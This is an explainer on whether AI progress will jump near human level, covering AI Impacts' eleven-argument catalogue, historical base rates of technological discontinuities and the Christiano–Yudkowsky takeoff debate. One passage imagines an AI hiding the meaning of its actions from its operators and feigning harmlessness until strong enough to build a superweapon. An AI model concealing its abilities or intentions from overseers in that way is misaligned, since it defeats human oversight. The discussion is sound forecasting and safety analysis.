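# Arguments that AI progress will jump near human level, and how well they hold up

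## What counts as a jump in AI progress

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. Most debate about jumps concerns the approach to human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters expect AI to reach that level through a series of small improvements. Others expect AI systems to have limited effects on the world until one suddenly appears that is far better than all earlier ones.

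In February 2018 AI Impacts, a small research project run by Katja Grace, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page that collects eleven arguments for a sudden change, with replies and verdicts.

A few other people come up often in this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an abrupt and overwhelming change. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, also expects enormous change, but thinks weaker systems will transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The economist Robin Hanson was an early critic of the case for a sudden, localized takeoff. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the older arguments in detail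 around 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes a metric, such as a test score, substantially above what one would have expected from past progress. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

AI Impacts uses computer chess as a worked example, drawing on records from the SSDF, a Swedish association that rates chess programs by playing them against each other. It finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. This figure is the size of the jump divided by the yearly gain before it. In a hypothetical case, if the best program had been gaining 40 rating points a year, a jump of 200 points would be worth five years.

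The size of a jump is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so the same gain counts for more in a slow field than in a fast one. If a technology improves by one point a decade, a sudden gain of two points is a twenty-year discontinuity, though hardly anyone would notice it. A quantity that doubles every six months would have to grow by a factor of about a million in one step to make ten years of progress at once.

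The result also depends on how one draws the old trend, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment there. Suppose a score runs 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then leaps to 64. Someone who sees a yearly doubling will call the leap three years of progress. Someone who draws a straight line from 1 to 8 will get 24 years. That gap matters, since the group's claim that large jumps are rare concerns jumps of more than about ten years. (Its own chess example falls well short of that.)

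AI Impacts treats the first appearance of something separately from other leaps. The first Xootr scooter took the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure but is not interesting. The group also discounts metrics that are contrived to show a jump, that include needless detail, or that nobody is trying to improve. For example, the number of people using a particular version of an operating system rises sharply on launch day, but the number of people using operating systems does not. Similarly, the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might rise sharply if a rich person took an interest in them, without any change in the underlying technology.

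### Broken trends, high speed and short times

A jump is a departure from a curve. People often confuse this with how steep the curve is, or with how long some stretch of it takes, but the three can vary independently.

AI progress can be continuous and still very fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Everest, where each millimetre is only a little higher or lower than the next, but one still would not want to ski down it. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that involves rapid progress but does not require a jump. Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year.

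Conversely, there could be a large discontinuity even if human-level AI arrives slowly. A metric could advance by fifteen years' worth of progress in an afternoon and then stay flat for a decade, with human-level AI as far off as before.

An intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the next improvement in AI, is the most confusing case. AI Impacts includes it among its eleven arguments but concedes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. The group adds that if the growth rate rose high enough soon enough, people living through it might not care about the difference. The difference still matters for forecasting, because how often trends break doesn't tell us how steep they can get.

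The usual labels for takeoff speed do not identify jumps in progress. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, regardless of whether a trend breaks. On a page about takeoff speeds, AI Impacts lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). AI Impacts also notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

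### Christiano's test of slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a checkable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling in a growing economy would be part of a four-year doubling.

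Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. Christiano describes the fast alternative as growth going from 3% a year to 3000% a year without stopping at 30%. At 3%, output takes about 23 years to double and grows by less than 13% in four years. At 3000%, it doubles in under eleven weeks. If growth went straight from the lower rate to the higher, the first one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff would not count as slow.

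If growth holds at 30% a year for four years on its way up, output nearly triples, which satisfies the definition. One year at 30% is not enough, because three years at 3% followed by one at 30% add up to growth of only 42%. The definition therefore requires several years in which AI (or something else) has already made the economy grow far faster than it does today. Christiano's word "slow" is odd here, because such a takeoff could easily be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

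Yudkowsky did not think the fast alternative described his view. He commented on the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the comments were published with a conversation between him and Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year and then everybody dies within seconds, without growth ever reaching 3000%. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI that remakes the solar system in a few days may count as the latter. He also objected to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He allowed that the impact might come sooner relative to superintelligence, but said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big impact at a later date.

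Output can also jump when AI's contribution to it grows steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. In a made-up example, if AI starts at 0.15% of world output and its part grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%, total output goes from 100 to 104, then 121, then 259. It more than doubles in the third year, after growing by less than a third in the previous four years. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though there was no discontinuity in AI's contribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, likewise objects to using output growth as a proxy for takeoff speed, or at least to using it without a warning.

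The same history can count as a jump under one definition but not the other, because Christiano's definition concerns the order of events in the world economy, while AI Impacts' concerns one metric and its past.

### Before AGI or after it

A jump could also either produce AGI or follow it. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes two hypotheses: that AGI will emerge suddenly, and that it will have an "explosive aftermath", in which AI capabilities change abruptly once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a jump from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones, a discontinuity to AGI "rather than from" it. According to the entry, it is often unclear which of the two people mean by "hard takeoff".

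One can believe that progress will jump when AGI arrives without believing that it will jump afterwards, and vice versa. AGI might arrive by small steps over many years and then improve itself very quickly. Or a single discovery might turn mediocre systems into AGI, after which further progress is slow and expensive. Arguments about the simplicity of intelligence bear mainly on how AGI arrives, while arguments about self-improving AI bear mainly on what happens afterwards.

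Grace draws much the same line. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that her group's list concerns fast progress around the point of human-level AI rather than an intelligence explosion. She had in mind a discovery that takes people from a world like the present one to a world where impressive AI is either setting off an explosion or doing other things nobody had prepared for. The list is a little broader than that, since it includes the explosion as an argument and covers whether AGI is likely to produce a discontinuity or to follow one.

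### What depends on the answer

AI Impacts ties the question to two possibilities. One party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. Or there might be a single important "deployment" event, when somebody switches on the system that matters. The group says both arguably require some large discontinuity, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely a discontinuity is. Grace (2018) takes a slightly weaker position in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post that announced the catalogue. She allows that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, but thinks it less likely.

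The speed of takeoff affects how much people trying to make AI safe can learn beforehand. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that if takeoff is slow, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to get involved, though the outcome will depend on the usual messy political and economic competition, which no one controls. If takeoff is fast, he writes, there will be little warning.

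### The catalogue

AI Impacts published the catalogue on 23 February 2018 and last updated it on 26 May 2020. Grace announced it the day after publication, when Christiano's essay also came out. She wrote that he had had "basically the same idea at the same time". She started the catalogue out of frustration that people had been arguing about AI takeover for years, often in private, and hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. She thought a written summary would be a good start. She asked readers to send arguments she had missed or stated badly, and offered to consider short essays from people who could state them better.

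Each entry states an argument, gives counterarguments, and closes with a "status", which in most cases names the findings that would make the group change its mind. The eleven arguments, under AI Impacts' own names, are these:

1. Hominid variation: humans achieve far more than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them, so AI may change as abruptly near human level.
2. Brain scaling: modest differences in brain size seem to bring large differences in ability, so more hardware may do the same for AI.
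3. Intelligence explosion: AI that helps to improve AI makes each further step easier and faster.
4. One algorithm: intelligence may rest on something simple, which researchers could find in very few steps.
5. Deployment scaling: once one AGI exists, making a great many more takes little extra effort.
6. Train vs. test: finding and training an AGI takes far more computing power than running one, so the hardware for vast numbers of them will already exist.
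7. Starting high: the first working AGI may already be very strong on a measure that matters.
8. Awesome AlphaZero: DeepMind's AlphaZero, a single system that learned several board games, may have been a jump, and similar technology may bring others.
9. Uneven skills: a machine that is good enough to replace a person in every part of a task will be far better than a person at some parts.
10. Payoff thresholds: steady technical progress may reach a point at which a small gain in ability brings a large gain in value or power.
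11. Human-competition threshold: in a world that humans dominate, going from slightly worse than them to slightly better may be just such a point.

AI Impacts has worded its overall verdict in two ways. On its original site, it writes "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen" to expect a large discontinuity in AI progress above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". (The base rate is how often technologies in general show large jumps.) On its wiki, it instead writes "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments". The wiki wording sounds slightly more like a report on the literature and less like one on the group's own views, but the eleven entries are the same. Both versions add that many thinkers disagree and that the group considers the question open. Further down, AI Impacts calls the arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

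Grace was just as tentative when writing for herself. She didn't find any of the arguments that compelling yet, but she thought she was "probably missing things" because many people who had thought about the subject gave substantial probability to a takeoff within one project.

It is hard to say how much the catalogue itself changed opinion. In a 2020 discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that belief in discontinuous progress had declined over the previous three years among people who worry about the long-term future, and he gave much of the credit to Christiano's essay. He counted Grace and Hanson among those who had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. Another participant mostly did not share this recollection, and suspected that newcomers had arrived with different views while the people already there had not changed their minds.

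## How often technologies jump

AI Impacts first asks how likely a large jump would be in a technology we knew nothing specific about, and considers the chance quite low. Each of the eleven arguments therefore has to show that AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies. An argument that applies equally well to audio players fails, because if it were right, we would expect to see jumps in all technologies.

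AI Impacts also relies partly on the base rate in its replies to the arguments for a jump. For instance, it allows that simple inventions might be unusually likely to cause jumps, but still expects few from them because jumps are rare overall. If the base rate were much higher than AI Impacts thinks, several of its conclusions would be weaker.

AI Impacts leaves measures that start at zero out of the base rate, so an entirely new ability counts only if it also improves something people could already do. The telegraph counts because ships had been carrying messages for centuries.

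### The historical investigation

The evidence comes mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They did not examine, or did not finish examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

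At each data point, the researchers decided what the trend had been so far. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else, and didn't search for better fits. They then worked out how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new point represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure that has been rising by 2 a year stands at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

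AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least 100 years of progress. A point far from a line through sparse or noisy data isn't very surprising, so AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. These 14 were in 12 of the trends (32%) but came from only ten events, because some events broke several records. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times, under different measures of structure height.

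The other nine events are the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten in detail. Before the 1858 telegraph cable, a message took over a week to cross the Atlantic. For a 140-character message, the cable was a jump of 2,085 years. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would still have travelled faster by ship. The cable also failed after about a month.

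The transatlantic flight of 1919 was about four times as fast as the record ocean liner, a 351-year jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had been able to fly far enough to make the crossing. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. By the time aeroplanes could fly 1,600 miles, they had become much faster, so many years of gains in speed appeared in the Atlantic record at once.

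Nuclear weapons were the largest jump of the three, at about 7,000 years. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The size of the jump also depends heavily on the assumed curve. From these rounded figures, an exponential trend gives a jump of about 5,600 years, while a straight line gives about three million.

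The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends more on which trend is assumed. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, which amounts to around 400 years of progress on an exponential trend. However, Grace notes that the sizes of British warships, which she uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. On that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The ship was a commercial failure, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

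### Why the figures differ

Some discrepancies between Grace's post and the fuller report are trivial. Grace gives 37 trends at the top of her post but 38 in its summary, and the report gives 38. She also divides the 53 lesser events into five moderate robust ones and 48 less clear ones, while the report groups them together.

The catalogue is more outdated. It states that AI Impacts has verified "around five examples" of jumps larger than ten years. That was an early count from an unfinished investigation, but it was still there after the catalogue's last update in May 2020, six weeks after the report listed 63 events. Grace wrote in April 2020 that jumps now seemed more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The catalogue still calls the base rate "extremely low", which is hard to reconcile with her finding that large robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in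 the average trend.

AI Impacts also reports two yearly rates for large robust jumps. The first, about 0.1%, is the average of the rates for each trend. The second, about 0.02%, is the rate across all the years of all the metrics together. Very long records pull the second figure down. The data on structure heights, for example, include seven thousand years in which the tallest structures grew from five metres to thirteen.

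### What the selection does to the count

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its 32% is too high as an estimate for technological trends in general. If there were 400 comparable trends and the group's informants had pointed it to every one with a large robust jump, the true share would be 12 in 400, or 3%. The group calls its result a loose upper bound.

Other errors make jumps look rarer than they are. The researchers studied many trends for only part of their history, and the robustness test can exclude real jumps when the data are poor. For instance, the price of books fell sharply after the printing press, but it had apparently also fallen sharply when paper replaced parchment, and the price data are doubtful, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Grace also says that they found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking for them, which suggests that their informants weren't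 very good at identifying the trends with jumps.

One forecaster later tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind: 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, including aviation, candles, condoms and roller coasters. After reading briefly about each, the forecaster thought that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24% of the list. The forecaster guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps, leaving about 4 in 50, or 8%.

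The guess of a third is plausible but has little evidence behind it. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The forecaster had marked seven of those eight as big jumps.

The ratings are quick personal judgments by someone who was interested in jumps, and some are doubtful. One of the twelve is the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, but the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate when it appeared in 1959. Entries like "aviation" are whole fields with dozens of possible measures, and a jump in any of them counts, so the rate of jumps per technology is higher than the rate per metric.

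### From a count to a probability for AI

None of these figures is yet a probability that AI will jump near human level. They cover the whole recorded history of a trend or a field, while the catalogue is concerned with one stretch of it. Suppose that this stretch lasts ten years, that only one metric matters, and that AI is as jumpy as the average trend AI Impacts studied. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large robust jump is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Other starting points give quite different answers for the same ten years:

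| Starting figure | Further assumption | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, averaged over trends | one metric matters | 1% |
| 0.02% a year, all years together | one metric matters | 0.2% |
| 0.1% a year, averaged over trends | five independent metrics matter | 5% |
| 1.4% of new data points | one metric, with one new record a year | 13% |
| 8% of technologies, then 1% a year | AI is typical of the list of fifty | 0.8% |

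The 13% comes from AI Impacts' finding that 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large robust jumps. The 13% is probably too high for AI, because records in the historical data were often many years apart, so unexpected progress had more time to accumulate between them.

The 1% a year in the last row is the forecaster's estimate for technologies that jump at some point. The average wait for a first big jump was 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 1,055 years when printing was included and each technology was counted from its first mention, which would make the yearly rate about a tenth as high. The forecaster then raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump, at 2% a year if so, but admitted having no principled method for this.

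A hundred years is also an odd threshold for a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by about 10³⁰, and even a ten-year jump would be dramatic. AI Impacts found robust jumps of at least ten years in 16 of its 38 trends, so jumps of a size plausible for AI are somewhat more common than the table suggests.

Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in measures that people care about only indirectly. It classed 73 of the 88 as jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the work. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Three measures of overall value had none, though Grace warns that overall value was particularly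 hard to measure. If what matters about AI is its usefulness or power, the lower rates are probably the better guide, but they come from very few trends.

If Grace's quick count holds up, a jump in AI progress would also be some evidence that further fast progress will follow. She found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She thinks the count should be checked before anyone relies on it.

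### Whether AI belongs with ships or with fission bombs

All these estimates treat AI as one more technology. Many people who expect a jump reject this, and Yudkowsky, for example, puts little weight on base rates. Suppose someone in 1800 had learned that a completely new physical process would one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. Records of the sizes of ships and buildings would have been almost no help in estimating how powerful such a bomb could get, since that depends on the physics. Similarly, on this view, what the first AGI can do depends on how intelligence works, and humanity, the only known case of general intelligence, did take over the world.

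The usual reply is that a base rate is only a starting point, to be adjusted in light of specific evidence. The discovery of fission was such evidence. Grace lists several unusual features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump: they drew on a newly discovered source of energy, spending rose sharply, it was already worth building them on a huge scale by the time people understood they were possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Someone who puts AGI in the same class should be able to point to something comparable. Otherwise, any start-up founder with a plausible story about an undiscovered fact could claim the same exemption from the base rate, even though most start-ups' products don't transform the world.

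The disagreement depends largely on whether general intelligence is different in kind from what existing AI systems do. If AGI comes from larger and better versions of those systems, it looks more like the product of a mature industry, and Christiano expects progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grows. If it needs a new principle, the atomic bomb is a better comparison, though even then a jump wouldn't be assured. The 90-kelvin superconductor followed a surprising discovery in basic physics and produced a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, but penicillin, an equally celebrated discovery, produced no jump in any of the syphilis trends AI Impacts looked at.

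*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* uses other reference classes. It compares AI with agriculture and industrialization, and raises the possibility that the right comparison is the emergence of a new, smarter species. These comparisons are more relevant to how much AI will change the world than to whether a trend will break. The historical counts of jumps give some reason to expect few on the way to AGI, but no reason to think AGI's effects would be modest.

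### How major advances usually arrive

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looks at what happened before and after inventions such as flight, the laser and penicillin. He finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. For example, the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop barely completed the flight. Inventors who want to show that something works at all tend to sacrifice everything else. They then use what they learn from the crude version to build a useful one.

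Technologies often improve very fast after the first version. Nuclear weapons went from about 25 kilotons to 25 megatons, a factor of a thousand, in less than ten years. Lesser-known advances tend to come shortly before the famous one, and counting them sometimes removes most of the apparent jump. Experts often disagree about which methods will work until one of them does. If AI followed these patterns, the first AGI would be poor, its successors would improve quickly, and specialists would still be arguing about the right approach shortly before it arrived.

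Korzekwa's clearest exception to the first pattern is the nuclear bomb, which was a usable weapon from the start. He attributes this to the project's circumstances as well as the physics. Its scientists worked in a hurry and in secret with extremely scarce material, so they had to solve many practical problems before they could test the basic principle. He hasn't rigorously checked how widely any of the patterns hold, and many of his examples come from AI Impacts' search for jumps, so they aren't a random sample of inventions.

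## The claim that a slightly weaker AI comes first

If people can nearly always build a crude version of a thing before a good one, as Korzekwa's examples suggest, something close to AGI should exist before AGI does. This is the most general argument against a jump. Many of AI Impacts' replies to its eleven arguments and many of Christiano's replies in his 2018 essay take this form. Christiano answers people who expect AI to improve itself explosively by arguing that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come first. He also argues, in reply to people who expect powerful AI to spread very fast, that somewhat weaker AI will take an intermediate length of time to deploy.

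### Two premises

Christiano's first premise is that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, since the worse one is easier to build. His second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring. If both are true, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already made very strange.

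The first premise does little to support the conclusion without the second. Suppose AI reaches 95% of some decisive level of ability in one year and 100% the next. If its effect on the world is proportional to its ability, most of the change has happened by the end of the first year. If AI has no effect until it reaches 98%, none of it has, even though ability rose just as steadily. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society is transformed.

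The first premise also does not specify how much earlier the weaker AI comes. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky complains that Christiano writes "before" as if it meant five years before, when it could mean five days. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires a gap of years, because the weaker AI has to double world output over four years.

Christiano argues that the profit motive would lead someone to build a slightly weaker AI first. If a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he says, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform the world. The same reasoning applies to that weaker AI, and to each one before it.

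This claim assumes that people are trying to build AGI. If AGI emerged as a side effect of other work, nobody would have been pushing for the weaker versions, and it might well arrive abruptly. Christiano replies that he expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky agrees that it won't be a side effect, because he thinks AGI is easier to build on purpose than by accident. But he expects the AGI that matters to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything a company could sell at the time, so the two still disagree about the second premise.

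### How far Christiano's doubts go

Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, and writes that using powerful AI to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth". He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the world just before the explosion will look much like today's or will already have been transformed by AI.

Christiano isn't certain about that either. Alexander had thought of him as the leading gradualist, but learned from talking to him that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano is therefore a gradualist mostly in comparison with Yudkowsky.

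### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky largely grants the first premise, because he thinks one can always look back and find some sense in which it was true. He calls the second a "massively invalid reasoning step". He argues that an AI with 95% of the ideas behind a later AI may not have 95% of its ability, and that an AI with 95% of the later one's ability may not have even 10% of its effect.

One of his examples is the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, a pile that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An almost critical pile did exist an hour earlier. A pile's behavior depends on how many neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation. If the number is 0.999, the chain reaction dies away, and if it is 1.001, the reaction grows. Piles with these two numbers are nearly identical as pieces of engineering, but after 10,000 generations the first has about one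 22,000th of the neutrons it started with, while the second has about 22,000 times as many.

He also knows of no forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today, and no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its inventor's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He adds that chimpanzees, in his view, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the planet.

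Amazon is a weaker example than the pile. A company's market value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so a slightly better shop can take nearly all of a slightly worse one's customers. This helps Yudkowsky's argument if AGI matters mainly because it outcompetes everybody else, but is less relevant if what matters is how much useful work AI can do.

An AI's effect can also lag behind its ability because the AI, or the people running it, choose to wait. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing. A later AI that was confident of hiding everything would act. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs to reach 800 to build a superweapon. Its best strategy is to look harmless for a year, which everybody else would see as disappointing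 progress.

Governments and institutions could keep weaker AI from having much effect even if it is capable and its owners are eager to sell it. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and that nearly all the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save very little time. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, since most have nothing to do with language. He expects rules of this kind to hold back AI until it is powerful enough to ignore them. In his picture, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

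Alexander calls the objections about regulation and concealment "contingent" because they only explain why economic figures wouldn't show the growth in AI's underlying ability, which might still be smooth. The examples of the pile and the chimpanzees are meant to support a more fundamental objection, that ability itself may jump.

The next day, Yudkowsky added another objection: Christiano's argument about profits works only if plenty of competent investors can already see which path leads to AGI. In that case, somebody would spend a hundred million dollars on that path before anybody else spent a billion. But inventors often succeed in a neglected part of a busy field. When a few physicists built the first atomic pile, armies were spending huge sums on research, but almost none of it on piles. Yudkowsky thought a trillion dollars might likewise go into AI while the decisive prototype is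 "off to one side". He could imagine AGI coming from the path that gets most of the investment, as faster chips have, but he asked how Christiano could be confident that it would.

He also objected to where Christiano put the burden of proof. Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, lists arguments for a fast takeoff, finds that each might fail, and returns to the default. One could instead start with a fast takeoff as the default and find that the arguments for a slow one might fail. This is a fair criticism of the essay's structure, but AI Impacts' later historical work gives some support for Christiano's default. Large jumps were uncommon even among trends the group had picked because they might contain one. However, that work included only three measures of overall value, which is what the second premise is about.

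### Christiano's answers

In the conversation that followed, Christiano restated his main claim in a form that doesn't depend on counting ideas. Whatever the world-ending prototype does, he said, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If it can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system built years before could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off instead. This is a good answer to the idea that a very fast process could appear from nowhere. It doesn't fully answer the pile example, because a pile just below criticality doesn't produce a slower explosion. Christiano said he didn't believe any of the models in which AGI has such a threshold.

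He also thought that if weird prototypes can leap from doing nothing to ending the world, as Yudkowsky believed, some should leap from doing nothing to earning $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky blamed bureaucracy for the lack of such leaps in earnings, and added that the world-ending system would be special because it would be the first to cross the threshold.

Christiano distinguished single projects from the best work in a field. A struggling project may suddenly start to work when its programmers learn the right training trick. Leading projects have usually found the easy improvements already, so they rarely gain as much from one idea. He accepted that a neglected field can leap when a large laboratory takes over from lone programmers, and he explained progress in Go this way. But he thought even that jump was worth only a few years. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars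 on research by the time of AGI. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

As for regulation, Christiano listed things that AI could help make without overturning the law: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world refuses to open its borders. Christiano also thought that AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year by taking over existing spending on technology, which wouldn't require legalizing anything.

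Christiano did think a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. Regulation could therefore cause the kind of takeoff he otherwise considers unlikely, by letting unused ability build up.

### Whether world output is a good measure

Christiano's test for slow takeoff depends on how fast AI's part of the economy grows as well as on whether its progress is smooth. In a comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he considers a case where AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, and total output goes from two units to four. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces only 1/81 as much as people, so total output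 nearly doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling.

Tripling is therefore roughly the dividing line. The same arithmetic for other rates, if human output stays constant, gives these results:

| AI output each year | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
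|---|---|---|
| grows 2.5 times | 200% | 185% |
| grows 3 times | 100% | 98% |
| grows 4 times | 50% | 50% |
| grows 10 times | 12.5% | 12% |

AI output grows smoothly in every row, but only the first two rows count as a slow takeoff, and the second does so only with a small contribution from human growth.

Christiano thought the real economy would be slower than this model, mainly because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI would raise output well before it could replace anyone. New computers also take time to build. On the other hand, AI systems might work mostly on AI research while most people do other things, which would speed up AI progress while AI was still a small part of the economy. Another commenter thought that working together would add almost nothing, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole, but agreed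 that a slow takeoff was likely if it did add more.

In the same comment, Christiano raised his estimate for a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that was for cases close to the dividing line between fast and slow. His estimate for the really abrupt scenarios had dropped below 10% and was still falling. He had moved towards Yudkowsky by his own test, but further from him on the question they had argued about. He also expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how one values AI research relative to other mental work.

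World output can also be a late signal. Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of the future before growth picks up, for instance because winning a war or an election takes less time than rebuilding the world's factories. European powers had conquered much of the Americas by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution made the world economy grow quickly.

Davidson's forecast, by comparison, tracks the share of jobs that AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them yet, so it avoids most of the trouble with regulation and slow adoption. It gives less support to the first premise because, as Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, most of his analysis assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with more computing power and better algorithms.

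### Short doublings in economic history

If history supports Christiano's test, economies should rarely have doubled in a short time without first doubling in a longer one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks this against estimates of world output since prehistory, taken from Wikipedia. For each date, it calculates how long the latest doubling had taken and whether the economy had already completed a doubling in at most four times as long. An economy that doubles in 100 years passes if an earlier doubling took 400 years or less.

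They found two apparent failures. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without ever having doubled in as few as 24,000 years before that. The records for that period are sparse, so the researchers had to estimate. Output grew by $0.6 billion over the last 15,000 years for which they had figures before 10,000 BC. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The second case roughly coincides with the start of agriculture.

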